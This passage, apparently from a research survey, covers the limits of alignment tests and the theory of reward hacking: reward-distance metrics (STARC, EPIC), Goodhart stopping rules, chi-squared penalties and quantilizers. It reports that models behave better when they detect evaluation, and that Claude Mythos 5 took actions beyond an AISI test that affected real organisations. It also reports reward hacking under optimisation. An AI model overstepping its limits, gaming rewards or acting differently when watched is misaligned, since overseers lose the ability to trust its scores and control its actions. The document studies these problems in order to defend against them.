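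OpenAI's bad result is the best argument for a developer's own tests, because the company had a commercial reason to want a good one. Most of the faults described so far raise scores, because judges may be lenient towards related models, the specification may share the policy's blind spots, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better. A bad score occurs despite these faults, which makes it more credible than a good one. People can also confirm a failure by reading the transcript. A good score is harder to confirm because it is taken to cover situations that nobody has examined.

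How far this asymmetry holds depends on two error rates. Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious flaw. For four hypothetical tests, the table shows how likely a model is to have such a flaw after it fails or passes.

| Flawed models that fail | Sound models that fail | Chance of a flaw after a failure | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |
| 10% | 2% | 56% | 19% |
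| 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |

With the test in the top row, a failure raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 86%, and a pass lowers it only to 11%. If flawed models learn to recognise the test and only 10% of them fail, a pass barely lowers the chance of a flaw. When a test catches nearly every flaw but also raises many false alarms, a pass is more informative than a failure.

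Current alignment tests are probably closest to the top two rows. Developers can keep false alarms low by reading the transcripts that a judge flags. They have no comparable way to find the flaws the judge misses, because nothing flags those transcripts for review.

Claude Mythos 5 shows that a good general alignment score does not rule out misbehaviour. In the model's card, Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than every other earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, which did a little better. Anthropic also warned that the model sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Then, in nine of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and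 turned off some safeguards, and accepts that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. After the summer's incident disclosures, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

A failed test can also mislead, because a model may behave worse than it would in real use when the setup suggests that nothing is at stake. In the four incidents that Anthropic searched for, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Reading the transcript confirms what the model did, but not that it would do the same for a real user.

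The developer's response to a failure also matters. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are flawed and the test catches ten of them, with no false alarms. If the developer discards those ten, 10 of the remaining 90 are flawed, or 11%. If it instead retrains them until they pass, and this only hides the flaw in half of them, 15 of the 100 passing models are flawed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Its system card also reports more signs that it knew when it was being evaluated, so its scores are harder to interpret than its predecessor's.

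A model can pass every test and still fail many times in use. If a judge finds no misconduct in 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misconduct rate is about 0.1%, or 0.2% if the judge misses half of all cases. At a million conversations a day, 0.2% is 2,000 conversations a day. Both limits assume that the scenarios resemble real use and that the model treats them as real.

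Detecting a failure helps only if some result would stop a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk, but complains that the company's risk ratings depend on judgements made after seeing the data. On biological risk, he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Fixing such numbers in advance would make a failure harder to explain away.

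OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with adversarial auditing and with monitoring during training and deployment, according to *How we measure alignment* (2026). In December 2026, staff from the research group Transluce were due to begin a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception and similar conduct.

### Should a number drive auditing research?

Researchers disagree about how to tell when an alignment test has improved. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes building a standard set of models with known flaws and measuring how often an auditing agent finds them. A new tool, such as a way to search the training data or read a model's activations, would count as progress if it helped the agent find flaws more often.

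Marks, who works at Anthropic, argues that alignment researchers lack a signal like prediction error, which researchers developing new model architectures can use to check their progress. Marks says alignment researchers mostly learn how a project went from how the paper is received, and a few prominent people decide what seems promising.

Richard Ngo replied that this gets science backwards, because major advances bring new concepts and nobody can write the test for a new concept in advance. If physics after Galileo had become a contest to improve a number, physicists would not have known which number to choose. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, instead of optimising proxies that someone else designed. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

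Marks agreed about bad metrics, but answered that he was proposing one particular measure, which critics should judge on its merits, and not calling for metrics in general. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He added that Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem, whether or not it involves a number.

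Marks is right that the agent's success rate is not an own-terms score in the way that an audit score is. Researchers planted the flaw and know the right answer, so an agent cannot raise its success rate by being lenient. Ngo's objection is strongest against the test's weakness, which is the choice of flaws. Researchers cannot plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, so a high success rate does not show how much remains undiscovered.

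Others in the discussion accepted the idea but doubted the test models. Ryan Greenblatt worried that these models would differ too much from the most dangerous cases. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works well, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. Fabien Roger thought most of the value lay in building good test models, since a given method often finds a particular flaw either almost every time or almost never. Raising a detection rate from 50% to 60% would then matter less than finding a flaw that existing methods always miss.

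Marks estimates that the only high-quality test model for open-ended audits took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though he thinks he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months. Because his team had only one, they had to use it both to develop the agent and to test it. He also fears that tools could end up working only on planted flaws, and suggests adding flaws that users found in released models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

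Anthropic has since had AI agents search for training methods that improve a model's scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The resulting model was still safer when Anthropic tested it with Petri. This test guards against methods that merely fit the benchmarks, but Petri also relies on a model judge and invented scenarios. Anthropic calls such evaluations only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

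## Guarantees from the distance between two reward functions

A learned score can bound the true loss only under some assumption about how the learned reward relates to the true one. The most natural assumption is that the two are close. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out what "close" must mean for true regret to stay small however strongly developers optimise the learned reward.

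The theorems use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and earns a reward at each step. A discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.9, delaying a reward by one step reduces its weight by 10%. The true value J(p) and the learned value J′(p) of a policy p are now the averages of its total discounted reward under the true and learned reward functions. A language model answering one prompt is a simple case in which the agent makes a single choice among all possible answers.

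### Why numerical distance fails

Euclidean distance, which treats each reward function as a list of numbers, is a poor measure of how differently two reward functions rank policies. Suppose R gives three actions rewards of 0, 1 and 2. R and 100R are 221 apart but rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are only 0.0045 apart but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) reject Euclidean distance for this reason in *STARC*.

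Developers could instead train a policy on the learned reward and see how well it does. This takes a lot of computation, and a good result may not carry over to new conditions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, so the learned reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

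### Reward functions that rank policies identically

A useful distance should ignore any difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as every reward being multiplied by the same positive number.

Another is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It assigns every state a number, called its potential. At each step, it adds to the reward γ times the potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves. The added terms look like a bonus for progress, but over time they cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change.

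For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 at the start of a corridor, 5 in the middle and 10 at the end. An agent that walks to the end and stays there receives 4.5 for the first step and 4 for the second, which discounting reduces to 3.6. It then receives −1 for every further step, for a discounted total of −8.1. The sum is zero, the same as for an agent that never leaves the start.

When an action's outcome is random, a third harmless change is to alter the rewards for the possible outcomes while keeping their expected value the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for the first and 0 for the second is equivalent to a reward of 5 for each. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into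 the other.

### Building a STARC distance

STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. It names a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues compute in three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping and differences between chance outcomes. One way is to fix a reference policy, such as acting at random. Each action's reward then becomes the value of taking that action once and following the reference policy afterwards, minus the value of following the reference policy from the start.
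2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that R and 100R become identical.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, for example the Euclidean distance.

With Euclidean size and distance, the result is 0 for rewards that rank policies identically, 2 for exact opposites, and about 1.41 for rewards at right angles. Two random rewards in a large environment would also give a result close to 1.41.

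Suppose three possible answers have true rewards of 6, 5 and 0, and learned rewards of 50, 60 and 0. For a single choice and a random reference policy, the first step just subtracts each list's average from its rewards. After rescaling, the true rewards are 0.51, 0.29 and −0.81, and the learned rewards are 0.29, 0.51 and −0.81. The distance between the two rescaled lists is 0.31.

### What a small distance guarantees

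A distance is sound if it limits the true loss from following the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward ranks policy p₂ at least as high as p₁. Soundness means that

J(p₁) − J(p₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × distance

where max J and min J are the true values of the best and worst policies. The constant U depends on the environment and on the chosen version of the distance, but not on the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If p₁ is the truly best policy and p₂ is the best by the learned reward, the inequality bounds true regret after unlimited optimisation.

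The proof follows the earlier split of true regret into three brackets. Once both rewards are standardised, their values for any policy differ by at most a constant times the distance. This bounds the two outer brackets, which measure how much the learned reward underrates one policy and overrates the other. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because the learned reward ranks p₂ at least as high. Multiplying by the size of the true reward then converts the result back to its original unit.

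For a single choice among n options and the Euclidean version of the distance, U = √(n/2) is large enough, because the probabilities in two policies differ by a vector of length at most √2, and the length of the centred true reward is at most (√n)/2 times its range. In the example with three answers, the bound is 1.22 × 6 × 0.31 = 2.3, while the loss from choosing the answer with the highest learned reward is 1.

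The bound becomes much weaker as the number of options grows. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0. The learned reward is correct for all of them except one worthless answer, which it scores slightly above 1. The distance is only 0.02, but full optimisation selects the worthless answer and loses the entire range. The theorem still holds because U is 71, which makes the bound 1.4 times the range. Language models choose among vastly more answers, so even a tiny distance could make the bound too weak to guarantee anything.

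STARC distances are also complete, which means that a large distance implies a large worst-case loss. For any two rewards, there are policies p₁ and p₂ such that the learned reward ranks p₂ at least as high as p₁, but switching from p₁ to p₂ loses at least L × (max J − min J) × distance. L is another constant that depends on the environment. Training may never make that particular switch, so a large distance does not prove that the trained policy will be bad.

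Skalse and colleagues show that any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Another distance that meets both conditions can therefore improve on STARC only by a constant factor, though that factor can be large, as the 10,000 answers show.

### EPIC and why its bound is weaker

The best-known earlier distance is EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), from Gleave and colleagues. It removes potential shaping and then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen sample of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

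Optimising the learned reward fully, instead of the true one, then gives

true regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K is an upper limit on the ratio of how often either optimal policy takes a step to how often that step appears in the coverage distribution. Suppose γ is 0.99, K is 10 and every true reward is either 1 or −1. The total discounted reward then lies between −100 and 100. The bound is smaller than that range of 200 only if the distance is under 0.0125, which requires a correlation above about 0.9997.

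Skalse and colleagues object that this bound scales with the size of the reward instead of the range between the best and worst policies. The range matters because a guarantee of losing at most 5 points is worthless if the best and worst policies are only 5 points apart. Adding large shaping terms to the true reward changes neither the EPIC distance nor the difference in score between any two policies, but it increases ‖R‖ and loosens the bound. They prove that EPIC is not sound in their sense. It isn't complete either, since two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment can have an EPIC distance above zero.

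EPIC partly makes up for this by not depending on how actions lead to new states, so its bound can apply to environments that the developers have not seen. STARC suits an environment that developers know or can at least sample from. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero.

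The coverage distribution matters a great deal in practice. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using steps from random movement, from an expert policy and from a mixture of both.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixed steps | True return after training |
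|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. With only random steps or only expert steps, Mirage therefore appeared closer to the true reward than a reward that trained a nearly ideal policy. Only a mixture of the two showed a problem with Mirage, because the expert steps took the agent around the wall and the random steps then moved it away from the goal.

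Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions each. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. DARD, a 2022 variant of EPIC that uses the environment's dynamics, reached 0.782, and the STARC version described above reached 0.856. Replacing Euclidean size and distance with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one poor choice of measures reduced EPIC's to 0.052.

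These correlations support using STARC to rank reward functions, but they don't show whether its bound is tight enough to be useful. In larger environments, sampling error also makes the distance hard to estimate accurately. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of the correct 0, and the distance to its negation was 1.71 instead of 2. These estimates ranked the rewards in the expected order, but using them in the soundness inequality would have given badly misleading bounds.

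### Why almost no imperfect reward is safe at every step

A stricter standard requires that improving the learned reward never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards unhackable if they meet this standard, so that no change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the learned reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the learned and true rewards are unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the learned reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

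Even the first pair fails once the robot can act at random. If a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time switches to cleaning only the attic, the learned reward rises from 0.9 to 1, while the true reward falls from 1.9 to 1. The switch would look like progress but make the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank policies identically or one of them values every policy the same. The same result holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. This is because a policy's value is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in even slightly different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

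Useful exceptions exist for a finite list of policies. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as particularly strict and establishes unhackability only between the best policy for its repaired reward and one reference policy. The 2022 result is weak evidence that training will go wrong, since a harmful step may exist even if no algorithm takes it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

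### Stopping before the true reward can fall

If developers know how far the learned reward can be from the true one, they can calculate when to stop optimizing the learned reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts for each action in each state. A reward is a direction in this space. The angle between two rewards, after removing the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies, is a STARC distance.

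Suppose the true reward is at most θ degrees from the learned one, and a training step moves the policy at φ degrees from the learned reward. In the worst case, the step is at θ + φ degrees from the true reward. The true reward is certain not to fall as long as this sum is at most 90 degrees, which is equivalent to

gain in learned reward per unit of movement ≥ sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

Training should stop when the gain drops below this level. If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the learned reward is rising at 17% of the steepest rate. At 30 degrees it has to stop at 50%, and at 60 degrees it has to stop at 87%.

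Training tends to reach this point because probabilities cannot be negative. At first the policy can move straight towards higher learned reward. When some action's probability reaches zero, the policy has to turn and move along the boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments. Without the stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With the rule and the correct angle θ, it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward within θ could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. It therefore makes most sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

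The guarantee depends on estimating the angle between the two reward functions correctly. Developers who overestimate it stop optimizing too soon, and if they underestimate it, the worst case is as bad as having no stopping rule.

### The missing true reward

The main objection to all these guarantees is that computing the distance requires the true reward. If developers had it in a usable form, they would need a learned one much less. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a learned reward with the true one is rarely possible outside benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise recommends distance measures for datasets that contain true rewards.

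Developers can sometimes make the comparison with the true reward only once, by using expert judgements to build a reference reward. They still have to show that the reference is close to the true reward, say within 0.05. Any learned reward within 0.10 of the reference is then within 0.15 of the true reward, because EPIC and STARC both satisfy the triangle inequality.

Gleave and colleagues suggest another use for cases with no true reward. Developers could train several reward models with different methods or data, measure the distances between them and look for clusters. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods reached a similar result.

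A large distance between two learned reward functions shows that at least one is inaccurate. If they are 0.4 apart, for example, the triangle inequality implies that at least one is 0.2 or more from the true reward function. A small distance doesn't show that either is accurate, because both may have the same error.

Suppose each of two reward models scores an answer as its true quality, plus an error that both models share, plus a small error of its own. Quality and the shared error each have a variance of 1, the individual errors each have a variance of 0.05, and all of them are independent. The two models' scores correlate at 0.98 with each other and 0.70 with true quality. By EPIC's formula, the models are 0.11 apart, but each is 0.39 from the truth. Adding a hundred more models with the same shared error would produce a large group of models that are close to each other but far from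 the truth.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that every model shares. Suppose every model gives an answer 8 points. The answer's true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 with every model overrating it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so any measure of disagreement is too. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about the errors.

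*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the gold reward if the reward models' errors are unbiased. If the reward models share errors, averaging does not remove them, as with panels of judges, and the language model trained on the average still exploits them.

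*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models resisted exploitation better than single ones, especially if their members came from separate pretraining runs, but still failed where all the members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy fell late in training with a single judge, and also when the reward was the average verdict of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

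Outside evidence has errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if developers use a single stronger judge in place of the truth, they cannot distinguish random noise in that judge from an error shared by all the models. Developers can separate the two with two outside checks, provided that the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. A program that verifies answers exactly and a separate judge are more likely to meet this condition than two closely related language models.

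## Guarantees from correlation and limited optimisation

A small reward distance limits the true loss even under unlimited optimisation, but developers can rarely show that the distance is small. They can more easily check whether a learned score tracks the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, by sampling those outputs and having people judge them. Some guarantees need only this kind of evidence and a limit on how far training moves the policy.

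### A floor on the true gain

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies learned rewards whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero for the starting policy's behaviour. In one of its simulations, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the proxy reward is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. A policy trained only on speed parked a car on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic flow freely but left everyone behind that car waiting indefinitely.

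Their theorem turns a gain in proxy reward into a floor on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the trained policy's average reward minus the starting policy's, divided by the standard deviation of that reward across the starting policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is 1 less than the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. An unchanged policy has a χ² of 0. A policy that keeps a sixth of the starting policy's outputs, and makes each of them six times as likely, has a χ² of 5.

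Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 5, the term under the root is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 and the floor is (2 − 1.34) / 0.8 = 0.82, so true reward has risen by at least 0.82 standard deviations. If χ² is 20, the floor is (2 − 2.68) / 0.8 = −0.85. True reward may still have risen, but the theorem no longer rules out a fall. The floor is zero when χ² is 11.1.

The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the starting policy's outputs, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict, and its variance is 1 − r². Training can raise the average remainder only by changing how likely each output is, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this increase to at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². The rest of the proxy gain equals r times the true gain.

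Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the lowest true gain that is consistent with the same three numbers:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The floors in the two cases become 1.0 and −0.8. Both formulas reach zero at the same χ², so the tighter one gives a higher floor where a guarantee already exists but does not extend the guarantee to policies that have moved further. The condition for a guarantee is another form of the 90-degree rule of Karwowski and colleagues. A correlation of 0.8 puts the true reward 37 degrees from the proxy. When χ² is 5, the policy's movement is 27 degrees from the proxy, and the two angles add up to 64 degrees. When χ² is 20, the movement is 63 degrees from the proxy, and the total is 100 degrees.

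### Estimating the correlation

To estimate r, developers need trusted ratings of quality for a random sample of the starting policy's outputs. With 200 ratings and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.85. At the lower end, the floor reaches zero at a χ² of 9.0 instead of 11.1.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if the learned reward's average squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance in true reward, the correlation r between the two rewards is at least 1 − ε. An error of 20% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. The error has to be measured against the true reward, so a low loss on annotators' choices does not guarantee this correlation.

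Rare disasters are a harder problem than ordinary sampling error. Suppose one output in 10,000 is 1,000 standard deviations worse than average, and the proxy scores it like any other. Including such outputs cuts the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.08, because they account for nearly all the variance in true reward. A sample of 200 outputs would miss them 98% of the time, and the developers would then calculate a floor from a correlation that is much too high.

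### How far the floor reaches

For best-of-n sampling, χ² is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1) if no two answers have the same score. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and error, r is 0.71, so the floor is above zero only up to n = 12, although true quality keeps rising as n grows. The floor is this low because the theorem also covers cases where errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, which cannot be ruled out from r alone.

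Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so a χ² below 11.1 requires a KL divergence below 2.5 nats. Wang and colleagues' final policies were at least 112 nats from their starting points. At that distance, and with their proxies' correlation of about 0.71, a positive floor would require a proxy gain of more than 10²⁴ standard deviations. The theorem is therefore useful for mild selection, but it cannot guarantee improvement in a training run like theirs.

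Even mild optimisation does not always give a positive floor. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a floor above zero. The floor also does not apply to a policy that does anything the starting policy never does.

### What a chi-squared penalty achieves

The theorem suggests training on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. In one, a policy chose insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measured the patients' health risk, while the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin. In another, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

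The table gives the median true reward over five runs. A penalty on actions compares the choices the two policies make in each situation, while a penalty on visits compares how often they reach each situation and take each action there. For a language model that writes a single response, the two penalties are the same.

| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
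| None (starting policy) | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on visits | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| χ² penalty on visits | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −43.4 | – |

In glucose control, penalising changes in which states the policy visits made far more difference than replacing KL with χ². Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the policy's actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in tasks with many steps, almost every penalty on actions fails to guarantee an improvement. The same problem applies to language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

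For the language model, the χ² penalty raised true reward by 0.57 and the KL penalty by 0.44. A model judge preferred the χ²-trained model to the starting model 52.8% of the time, and the KL-trained model 51.5% of the time. The χ² runs were also more consistent, with win rates between 52% and 54%, whereas one of the five KL runs fell to 12%.

These results show that the penalty can work, but they don't show that the floor was positive. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best of several penalty strengths, which they could identify only because they had the true reward. The best strength could be much lower than the theorem's value. In a pandemic simulation, the best strength for the χ² penalty on visits and actions was 0.02 proxy standard deviations, which the theorem gives only for a correlation of 0.9998.

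Liu and colleagues instead trained policies against the worst reward function consistent with a chosen r. In their tests, this gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and similar true reward. They did not know r either, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. Because this procedure selects r as a training setting and does not estimate the actual correlation, the resulting worst-case return is not a guaranteed minimum for true reward.

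In another version, they assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Developers can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy could be exploiting. This version lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features left out of this sum.

### Why KL can miss a rare output

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. Suppose the starting policy writes a response once in a billion attempts, and the trained policy writes it once in a thousand. The ratio is a million, and its natural logarithm is 13.8. The response adds only 0.014 to the KL divergence but 1,000 to χ².

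This sensitivity also makes χ² hard to measure. A sample of a few hundred responses would probably miss the one that accounts for nearly all of the divergence. For agents, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratios with a classifier that tells the two policies' behaviour apart. To keep training stable, they discard the top and bottom 1% of the ratios when estimating χ². In this example, that would remove the response that dominates χ² and make the floor look much higher than it is. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier was also undertrained, and that training it more reduced how often policies went where the starting policy never had.

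### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove how badly a KL limit can fail. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error, and ask how often the starting policy produces extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed if it falls at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution.

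If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy makes extreme rewards more likely and leaves everything else almost unchanged. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces rewards above a million 0.001% of the time raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If it produces them 0.1% of the time, the average rises by about 1,500, and the KL divergence is still only 0.03 nats.

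The last policy behaves like the starting policy 99.9% of the time. If true value is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small KL divergence, so the huge proxy gain is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" here means only that optimisation does not improve true value. Aouad and colleagues' limit based on the KL budget does not apply, because it assumes normally distributed rewards.

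If the proxy reward has finite variance, a limit on χ² does rule this out, because the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations. The policy that raises the average by 15 at 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that KL divergence and proxy reward will more often rise together. They think the failure is more likely if developers hold KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then gain more by making rare errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good. A bounded reward prevents this failure but can create another problem. If developers cap the profits and losses counted in a trading system's reward, the system has no incentive to keep a loss from growing far beyond the cap.

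Current reward models show little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters to score random text, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's distribution on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. Producing the best string they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and rewards based on real-world outcomes such as profits may well have heavier tails.

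### Are errors independent of value?

KL penalties have a much better guarantee when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises average true value without limit if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. When error and true value are both normal with equal variance, the best policy for a budget of K nats raises average true value by √K standard deviations, which is 2 at 4 nats and 3 at 9 nats.

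The main objection is that, in practice, a proxy's errors depend on the kind of output being scored, so a proxy that works in familiar situations may fail in unfamiliar ones. An expert may judge ordinary proposals well but be fooled by a manipulative one. This error is not random noise added to the proposal's value, because what makes the proposal harmful also raises its score.

Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems not to hold in practice, but show that the assumption is hard to relax. In their counterexample, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. The proxy makes normally distributed errors on outputs within one standard deviation of the mean and none on the rest. If errors were the same size on every output, average true value would grow without limit as selection became stronger. Here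 it does not, because almost all of the very high scores belong to overrated outputs from the middle range. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches 0 as selection strengthens. The correct limit is 1, but in either case further selection eventually stops helping.

The evidence also suggests that error and value are dependent. If they were independent, favouring high-scoring outputs could not lower average true value. Yet training the language model without a penalty cut its true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Gao and colleagues had also seen gold reward decline under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains that decline, though they note that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors. On the evidence so far, light tails alone are a poor reason to trust a KL penalty.

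### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimisation and does not require the proxy to be accurate. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on the idea, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people take. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each action was in the base distribution.

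A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The expected value of any non-negative cost is therefore also at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times, so if people cause a crash with one trade in a million, the quantilizer causes one with at most one trade in 10,000, however badly the proxy overrates crashes. Best-of-n has the same limit with n in place of 1/q.

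Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what this implies for true reward. If true reward is the proxy minus a hidden cost, and the hidden cost averages k under the base distribution, then

average true reward ≥ average proxy reward of the top fraction q − k/q

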